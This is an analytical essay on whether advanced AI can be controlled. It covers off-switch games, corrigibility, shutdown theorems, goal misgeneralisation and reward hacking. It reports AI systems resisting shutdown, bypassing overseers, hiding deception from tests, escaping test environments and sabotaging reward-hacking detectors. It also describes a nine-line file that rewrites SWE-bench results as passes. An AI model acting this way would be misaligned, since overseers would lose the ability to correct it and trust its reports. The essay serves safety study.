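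In his interview with Gates, Duvenaud named incompetence as another limit. He thinks governments have already come close to ruining civilisation permanently, and that what saves people is that "these governments are incompetent" and eventually break down. If he is right, a more competent government with the same aims would be more dangerous. He also said that civilisation "really does need people to run it", and expected people who were no longer useful to lose their power. A dictator needs soldiers and tax collectors, who can refuse to cooperate, but an AI system would not have that problem if copies of itself could do those jobs.

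A defender of the reply could say that AI systems will hold each other in check, as states do. That might work, but it is a different argument. It depends on several AI systems having similar power and not colluding, and on the balance among them protecting people as well as the AI systems. We can't tell from human history whether either condition will hold.

The human record is also less comforting than the reply suggests. *AI Survival Stories* considers the risk of an alignment failure over thousands of years, and points out that states also pose a serious risk of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction over such a period. An AI that was no more dangerous than states would therefore still not be safe.

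### How much a small flaw matters

One reply is that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. People's values aren't perfect, and neither are the bridges engineers build. The reply is obviously right about ordinary products. A translation program that gets one sentence in a thousand slightly wrong is still useful.

Duvenaud's favourite analogy, by contrast, illustrates the danger of AI. He said primates built something "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", and now monkeys have no say in whether people keep their forests or cut them down. The analogy shows how little influence a weaker species may have. It is much less useful for estimating how likely that outcome is with AI, because monkeys did not design people, test them or have a chance to correct them.

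A better reason to worry about small flaws is that a more capable system can search more widely for ways to reach its objective. Suppose an AI chooses whichever plan it scores highest, and it scores all but one plan in a million correctly. That one plan would be a disaster, but the AI scores it above any good plan. If the AI considers 100 plans, it has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. If it considers ten million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it, even though its scoring is just as accurate as before.

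Real systems do not choose plans at random from a list, and their aims may be wrong in a different way. But the example shows why a good record can be misleading, since an owner might use the weaker system for years without ever seeing the flaw.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this sort of concern has "real force". But he is less worried than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make it central to their case for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His reason is that people don't have to build systems that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can. A system that does limited tasks in familiar ways could be safe even if its motives were somewhat flawed. He finds this most plausible for systems of intermediate capability, which people might use to help make later systems safe.

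This seems to be the best version of the reply. It replaces the claim that small flaws don't matter with a claim about which systems they matter in. It also makes safety depend on developers' restraint. A company that wants better plans than its competitors has a reason to let its AI consider ten million plans, and to give it longer tasks with less supervision. Perfect alignment may be unnecessary for the systems it would be wise to build, but people will be tempted to build systems that may come closer to needing it.

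### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned replies like these into survey questions. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used Claude to extract the main objections, and rewrote nine as short statements. Then 111 graduate students, published researchers and engineers rated how much they agreed with each statement.

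- 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly.
- 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own.
- 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.
- 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.
- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

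Only about a third of these experts, then, would give the simplest answer to the control question without qualification. The experts also do not fall into separate worried and unworried groups. The shares who thought the risks were overstated and who thought researchers should be concerned add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a disease and still want doctors to study it.

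Field described two views of AI after finding that certain answers tended to go together. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will lack goals, that people can turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. They also tend to want artificial general intelligence sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to want more caution and to expect drives for self-preservation to emerge.

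Michael Littman, a computer scientist whom Gates also interviewed, expressed the first view in a podcast reported by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2025): "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." One of Field's respondents wrote that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

These views are useful descriptions, but Field's data do not show that experts fall into two camps. Correlations between statements can arise just as easily when opinions vary gradually from one extreme to the other. On the statement that future AI systems will be tools without goals, the average answer was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.07. If half the experts had strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been about 2. Most experts probably answered near the middle.

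Not all safety specialists hold the agent view in its familiar form either. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews conducted with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Others put more weight on misuse, extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of human institutions.

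### Whether confidence comes from not knowing the research

Research on scalable oversight tries to let weaker overseers judge stronger systems. Field found that 15% of respondents who said they knew the idea at least fairly well agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

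Learning about AI safety may make some people worry, but knowledge and worry would also go together if the worry came first. People who already fear that AI will resist control have more reason to read about scalable oversight than people who think an off switch will always work. Those who choose a career in AI safety learn its vocabulary, and they were usually worried before they started.

The survey included very few safety researchers, but they could still have affected the result. At 9.3% of the sample, they should have numbered about ten, but the average ratings Field gives for them all match multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven. Their average on the statement about switching AI off was 1.29, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. About 26 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement.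 If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, removing them would raise the share who agreed from 15% to about 21%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

Other evidence also suggests that knowledge has a modest effect. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. One was by Russell, and another was a news article that did not mention extinction. None clearly changed the experts' opinions, but five minutes of reading is a weak test of how thorough knowledge of the field would affect them.

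In Gates's interviews, people heard the arguments before giving their opinion, and whether they had already heard of AI alignment made only a small difference to whether they accepted the argument about objectives. A little over half of those who had never heard of alignment called the argument valid, compared to a little over 60% of those who had. Of the 55 people who called it valid, 30 were new to the term.

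Field's survey also has the usual problem of non-response, because Field wrote to 1,090 people and about 10% answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

The paper's abstract also makes experts look less informed than they were by mistakenly giving 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so at least 37% knew something about it, and the share who had heard of it may have been higher.

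### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the strongest case for the tool view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal because they think people can shape and control it much as they have electricity and the internet. They count those as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

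They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A system may diagnose diseases well in a laboratory, but it has no effect on patients until a hospital adopts it and gives it access to records and equipment. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators ask for evidence. A system therefore has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. This leaves time to notice failures, and people can add safeguards outside the model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

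In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says people should assume every model is "capable of escape and self-reproduction", and safety should not depend on those things being difficult. He objects to measures that aim to keep the world out of a dangerous state altogether, because if such a measure fails, it fails suddenly. Society would then have no "immune system", because it would never have dealt with smaller versions of the same problem. Unlike the statement in Field's survey, this argument does not require AI systems to lack goals.

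The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not delay an AI company that uses its best systems itself. Such a company does not need a regulator's permission to let AI agents write its code and run its experiments. If that work sped up AI research enough, systems could become far more capable before outsiders had any experience with them. The smaller failures that were supposed to make society more resilient would then happen inside a few companies or not at all. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had a similar worry.

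A second difficulty is that a misaligned system might not fail on a small scale first. If it could tell when people were testing it, it could behave well in minor tasks so that people would give it more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix. OpenAI's tests did catch GPT-6.1 Astra's deception before its release, but nobody can know how many deceptions tests have missed.

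## The reply that the machine can be switched off

Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that "perhaps the most common response" from AI researchers was that people can always switch the machine off. Only about a third of the experts in Field's later survey agreed without qualification. The reply still deserves a careful answer, because a switch that always worked would make most other safeguards less important.

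Russell objects that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and acted to prevent its use, for the same reason as the coffee robot. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares", which is a correct description of how to win but hard to do against a better player.

Russell's comparison with AlphaGo assumes that the machine is an opponent. AlphaGo is easy to switch off because it plans only moves on a Go board. Russell's objection applies only to a machine that has both a reason to resist being switched off and the means to do so, and most of the theoretical work has been about removing the reason.

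### How uncertainty can give a machine a reason to wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, described a machine that would want to leave its off switch alone. It is considering an action worth *u* to a person. Its aim is to do what is best for her, but it does not know *u*. It can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields *u*.
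- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait while she either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose she knows *u* and judges correctly. She allows the action if *u* is positive and stops it if *u* is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(*u*, 0)]. A machine that doesn't wait must choose for itself whether to act or switch off, and the best it can expect is max(E[*u*], 0). Waiting is never worse, because max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

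For example, suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to move its manager to an earlier flight. It estimates a 60% chance that she would like this (+10) and a 40% chance that it would make her miss an important meeting (−20).

| Move | Machine unsure, manager always right | Machine unsure, manager wrong 20% of the time | Machine certain of +10, manager wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
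| Act | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | 3.2 | 8 |

If the manager is always right, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, since she blocks the change whenever it would hurt her. If she errs 20% of the time, she sometimes refuses a good change and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the assistant still waits. But an assistant certain that she would like the earlier flight expects 10 from acting and only 8 from waiting, so it changes the flight without asking.

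The assistant stops asking before it is certain that the change is good. With a manager who errs 20% of the time, it acts alone once it is more than about 89% confident. If she errs 5% of the time, the threshold rises to about 97%. This is a problem for highly capable systems because they are likely to be more confident than their overseers and to notice more of their overseers' mistakes, both of which give them less reason to ask.

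Sometimes a machine should ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that a machine could be just as confident that it should ignore a person, and be wrong.

The coffee robot never waits because it treats a person at the switch like a bolt of lightning. If the manager decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, halfway between acting and switching off, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off. It has to believe that her choice tells it something about *u*. When the machine's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

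Δ = *σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*

where *r* is how steeply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, on average, and *c* is the probability that she overrules what the machine would otherwise have done. More uncertainty (*σ*²) favours waiting, as does a person whose choices track the value of the action. A strong expectation in either direction (|*μ*|) counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

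A designer can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of value grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. Their model also assumes that the machine can learn about *u* only from the person. A machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn about *u* from that source, and then decide for itself.

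### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, which Russell proposes as an alternative to giving machines fixed objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he bases the proposal on three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from what people do.

In the basic version, a person knows her own preferences, and the machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have. It updates these probabilities as it observes her. She knows that it is learning, so she may do things partly to teach it. Russell lists results showing that, under certain assumptions, the machine will not leave her worse off on average, will generally defer when she tries to control it, and will tend to avoid changing things whose value to her is uncertain.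 He also lists open problems, such as what the machine should do when people want different things, and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Deference in these games depends on the machine having roughly the right prior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; CIRL is an older name for assistance games) gives an example of a wrong prior, in which one machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus. Half of the time, the error makes no important difference. The other half of the time, the faulty machine values an action at +54 when it is really worth −50, and takes it whatever the person says. This happens in 5% of cases, and the average loss across all cases is 2.5. The most that anyone can gain is 2, so the person would be better off without the machine.

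Adding an off switch didn't help, because the faulty machine calculated that ignoring the switch was best for the person. Carey then supposed that programmers had forced the machine to obey any instruction to stop. This made the game once again worth playing, with an expected value of 0.9. But when Carey gave the machine a route that avoided the point where the person could stop it, the faulty machine took that route.

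This seems to me the most damaging objection to relying on assistance games for an off switch. People want a switch mainly in case something else has gone wrong, and a mistaken prior is one of the most likely failures. Carey concluded that it would be better for shutdown to depend on one small component that engineers can check than on all of a machine's beliefs about human values.

A machine with the right prior may also avoid the switch if it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The code works on only one version of the person's operating system, the old or the new. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

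| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has the old version and agree if she has the new one, for an average payoff of 1. She and the assistant can raise the average to 1.75 if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The old code can at worst fail, and when the assistant asks, she can infer that it has the new code.

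The assistant bypasses her half the time, and she benefits. But she can't see the code, so she might not be able to tell this assistant from one that bypasses her for a bad reason. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often. If the machine can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision herself. But a highly capable system could have observed far more than she could understand.

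It is also unclear how to build this kind of uncertainty into today's models. Carey pointed out in 2017 that nobody can compute probabilities over every possible world and every possible set of human values, so designers would have to use approximations, and any of these could contain the crucial mistake. Language models don't have an explicit prior that a designer could set or inspect. A developer can train one to ask before it acts, but the results about assistance games don't guarantee that it will keep asking when the stakes are high.

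### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, approached the problem from the other direction. They assumed that programmers had given a machine a goal that might be wrong, and asked what could be added to make it accept correction anyway. They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They set five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button:

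1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it gets on with its normal task.

The obvious approach, rewarding the machine for shutting down when told to, can give it a reason to influence whether people press the off button. Suppose its task earns a reward of 10 and shutting down earns 4. The machine then gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15 instead, it gains by getting them to press the button, and it might do something terrible to make them.

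Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a way to balance the two, called utility indifference. It adds a correction so that the machine expects exactly the same utility from being shut down as from carrying on. The machine then has no reason to give up anything to make the button more or less likely to be pressed. Soares and colleagues analysed one version and found that it failed in two ways.

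The correction leaves the machine indifferent to whether shutdown works, so the machine fails the fourth requirement. If it were writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, it would not accept even the slightest delay to make the machinery obey the button, because the correction fully compensates it for anything that goes wrong after a shutdown.

It also has a strange incentive to press its own button. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it should expect 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The machine calculates what it expects to get using only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases. It therefore expects 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

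LeCun's answer to the coffee robot example was to add penalties for bad behaviour. Soares and colleagues argued that a penalty for deception would lead a machine with the wrong goal to look for kinds of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They thought it was a mistake to build a machine that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the search would fail.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of problems in which the machine can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. The proof applies to machines that maximise the total of one reward, so it does not rule out other designs.

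In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose dropping the third requirement and giving the machine the goal of being shut down. If it ever became able to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would also warn people how capable it had become. Soares and colleagues had worried that such a machine would manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. Their argument is most convincing when the machine can press the button itself, since it then has no need to threaten anyone.

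### Theorems about resistance to shutdown

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the conflict does not depend on an unusual goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates Thornley's main theorem and disputes what it shows about catastrophe.

Thornley's agent can try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. Five of the six assumptions are about consistent preferences and planning. For example, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about the interference itself. Given these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects after one. It leaves the button alone only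 if it has no preference between the two.

Thornley also found that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares more about the distant future will give up more now to control the button. Companies want agents that can work on long projects, so they have a reason to build patient ones.

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares even somewhat about what people want could behave similarly. As in the off-switch game, an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. Obeying may also matter to the agent for its own sake, contrary to the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that his dog sometimes disobeys too, but he is confident that it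 won't kill him. He thinks Thornley's point falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

He is right that the theorem doesn't prove that a dangerous machine would resist. But his reply also implies that an off switch isn't an independent safeguard against alignment failing. If a machine stops because it cares about what people want, the switch works only if alignment has at least partly succeeded.

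In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a conclusion similar to Thornley's with a different argument. They assumed that training had left an agent equally likely to have any of the reward functions that would have made it perform perfectly so far. They then considered an unfamiliar situation in which the agent can shut down or go somewhere else. Swapping two of the rewards turns any reward function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. The more other places the agent can go, the less likely it is to choose shutdown.

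Thorstad objects that this assumes training teaches nothing about new situations. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and modern AI systems also apply much of what they learn to new situations. This seems a good reason to reject the assumption of equal probability, but it doesn't show whether they carry over obedience when the stakes are high.

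One way around Thornley's theorem is to build an agent that has no preference about how long it runs but still tries to do well in whatever time it has. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid, where an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost at random whether to press the button, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time each choice gave them.

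Thorstad complains that this makes agents less useful. Even if a longer run gives access to a thousand more coins, the agent presses the button to extend its run only about half of the time. Thorstad is right, but people could reduce the loss by choosing to leave a useful agent running. It is harder to know whether a method that works on a grid will work on a system that makes plans over months.

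Experiments with current models have found that some of them resist shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions often reduce or eliminate the resistance.

### Switching off a system that does not resist

People can have trouble stopping even a machine that wouldn't resist. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator. None of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, and the man died ten days later.

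In the off-switch game, the machine announces its plan and waits for an answer. Real agents may take thousands of steps an hour, and a harmful step may look like the rest. The person who notices the harm may also be unable to switch the agent off. When OpenAI agents that had left their test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

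The reply is largely right today for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. But a developer can't switch off a model that anyone can download, because it doesn't control the computers that run the copies.

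Agents that start other agents cause a similar problem. Perez warns that stopping one part of such a system may leave the activity running elsewhere. In its definition of the shutdown problem, *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as off only if any agents working under it are off too. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), limited tests of individual agents can't show that people can correct the whole system, and a proper test would need to include agents that create successors.

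It isn't always clear what "off" should mean, either. Soares and colleagues ask what a machine should do if it is told to shut down while putting up a building. Stopping the cranes at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building down safely might require parts of the machine to keep running for days.

People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that stopping it would do more harm than letting it continue. The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of 0, but if a hospital relied on an AI system for its drug orders and staff rotas, shutting it down might be worth −25. A manager would then be right to let the system take an action worth −20, and the switch would be useless even though it worked perfectly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, known as passive loss of control,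 which can happen without any AI system resisting. People hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or have to keep up with competitors, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. In some of these there may have been nothing left to stop, so the figure isn't the rate at which an off switch would fail. Where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, people usually lacked the technical ability to stop it in cases of AI agents and physical harms, and the legal or institutional authority in cases of economic, social and information harms. Only seven of the forty laws and other governance documents that Perez examined contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

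### What impossibility results prove

Some researchers go further than Russell and argue that controlling highly capable machines is impossible. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI system does and ensuring that it always meets safety requirements, and argues that this is unattainable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for similar arguments, distinguishes four types of control, including one in which the machine follows direct orders and another in which it acts on what people probably meant. Under the first, a car told to stop might halt in the middle of a motorway. Under the second, it might pull over first, which would be safer but would rely on the car's own judgement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* presents the conclusion that people can't fully control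 a system with some autonomy, because they can't reliably control what they can't predict.

This is probably true of complete control, but people rarely need that much. The programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, yet they can close the program whenever they like. They only need to predict whether it will stop when they tell it to. A reader of *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, an essay that argues control is impossible, similarly complained that it considered two extremes and gave no support for its claim that nothing in between could work.

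Other arguments draw on computer science. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of systems, it is undecidable whether a system will have a given alignment property for every possible input, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer for every system in the class. The paper acknowledges that narrower alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

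The best-known result of this kind is that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. But anyone can set a timer that ends a program after an hour, and engineers can choose to build only programs whose behaviour they can prove. The undecidability results rule out a universal test for alignment but still allow a guarantee for a particular system designed to be checkable, although nobody has designed today's language models that way.

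Despite its title, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI can't tell who is asking, and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. Mattsson and colleagues show that if the AI always gives the defender enough help to find her best strategy, it also gives the attacker enough to find his. Once the attacker knows her best strategy, he can work out his own by solving a set of linear equations.

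In one of their examples, two players each guess which of two places holds a treasure. If both pick the same place, right or wrong, each gets half. If only one is right, that player gets it all. With no advice, each can expect 1/2. If the AI could tell only the defender where the treasure was, she could expect 3/4, but if it tells both players, she can again expect only 1/2.

Under the theorem, an AI that can't tell defenders from attackers can't be fully helpful to defenders while denying attackers full help in even one game. The theorem doesn't rule out a good compromise. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game in which the AI raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 by publishing some facts and withholding others. They also suggest screening users, asking them questions that an attacker would find hard to answer, and giving less precise advice. Their result is about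 people misusing AI, and it would also hold for an AI that always shut down when told to.

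## The reply that the machine will be given the right objective

In most of the earlier examples, such as the coffee robot and the chief executive told to maximise profit, the trouble starts with a bad objective. Some researchers reply that no competent designer would write such an objective.

Developers of today's language models choose texts, examples, graders and tests rather than writing out an objective, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. The reply therefore depends on the scores reflecting what people want, and on training producing a model that pursues what the scores reward.

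### How developers set objectives today

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that word a 50% chance, and 4.61 if it gave it a 1% chance. This objective is precise, but people don't generally want predictions of web pages for their own sake. A model with no further training might respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because many web pages continue that way.

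Developers then train the model on human preferences, a method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. It usually has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first score minus the second. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
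3. Reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. There is usually a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Developers want good answers, but in the first step they collect people's choices between answers as a stand-in, and a rater in a hurry may choose a confident answer over a correct one. The second step adds another approximation, because the reward model only estimates those choices from a limited sample. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model but learns from the same comparisons, so it also learns the raters' mistakes.

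Some developers also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. An AI model, instead of human raters, then chooses which of two answers better fits the principles. People can read and debate the principles, but the training signal is still an AI model's interpretation of them.

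For programming and mathematics, developers can often check results automatically instead of using raters, so the check stands in for what they want. A program that passes its tests may still not work, and sometimes a model can interfere with the tests. On SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically can rewrite every result as a pass. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that unless developers design such tasks carefully, reinforcement learning may produce unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

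### What happens when the objective leaves something out

Suppose a town council lets an AI system assign 100 hours of staff time a week. Staff can spend *a* hours answering residents' calls and *b* hours fixing the problems residents report. The first hours on each task do the most good, so the true value to residents is √*a* + √*b*. But the council measures only the hours spent answering calls. At the start, staff spend 30 hours on each task, and 40 hours are idle.

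| | Calls (*a*) | Repairs (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| Idle hours go to calls | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| Some repair hours go to calls | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| Nearly all hours go to calls | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Full optimisation of the measure | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

If the system uses the idle hours first, residents are much better off, and a council that checked at that point would conclude that its measure worked well. The value then falls as the system takes hours from repairs, but it drops below its starting level only when the last hour of repairs is gone.

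Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about the problem Russell described, in which an objective leaves out some of what matters. People care about *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's objective counts only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. If the system optimises that objective completely, people will eventually end up below any level of well-being one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

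- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.)
- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough.

The council's example doesn't meet the second condition. Repair hours can't go below zero, so the true value can't go below 10. If the system could also borrow money to pay for call handlers, and the council didn't count the debt, the true value might have no lower limit.

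The theorem holds whichever attributes the designer picks and however the system optimises them, so a designer who includes nine attributes out of ten eventually gets the same result as one who includes only one. This is a serious problem for the reply that designers will choose well. But the result could take a very long time to occur, and the theorem assumes that nobody changes the objective in the meantime.

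Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by relaxing these assumptions. If the system must leave everything outside its objective as it was, any gain on the measure is a real gain. The council's system would stop at 70 hours of calls and 30 of repairs. This rule is hard to give a machine in practice, because the machine would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

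People can also revise the objective at regular intervals so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. LeCun said Facebook did this when it noticed the effects of maximising clicks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can produce steady improvement, but only if people can see what state the world is in, and the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing the objective. LeCun's optimism is reasonable for a system that meets these conditions, but a highly capable system may well act too fast or do things too complicated for people to follow.

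Another remedy is to limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for doing so. The penalty for drifting from the original model already limits optimisation to some extent. There is evidence that developers need such a limit. In 2023, Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned reward model and judged the results by a more reliable standard. Quality first rose and then fell, much like the value to the council's residents.

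### When the measure is right but the system learns something else

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good measure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end.

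The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in training, so nobody could tell from the score which one the agent had learned. More varied levels would have helped, but a more careful definition of the reward would not have.

The council can fix its mistake by counting repairs. A developer who sees a system misbehave first has to work out which kind of mistake caused it, which is often difficult with language models because nobody can read a model's goals directly. Goal misgeneralisation is the more worrying kind for control, because a model that had learned to please its graders could behave identically to one that had learned to do what people want, as long as the graders judged well.

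### Cheating in training and its spread to other misconduct

Reward hacking starts with a faulty measure, but it may teach a model something worse than how to exploit that measure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they chose because the model could cheat on them.

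The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things that training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but the misbehavior persisted when it worked as an agent.

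One simple remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to break rules becomes more like the rule-breakers in its training text, and that it no longer associates cheating with them when cheating is permitted.

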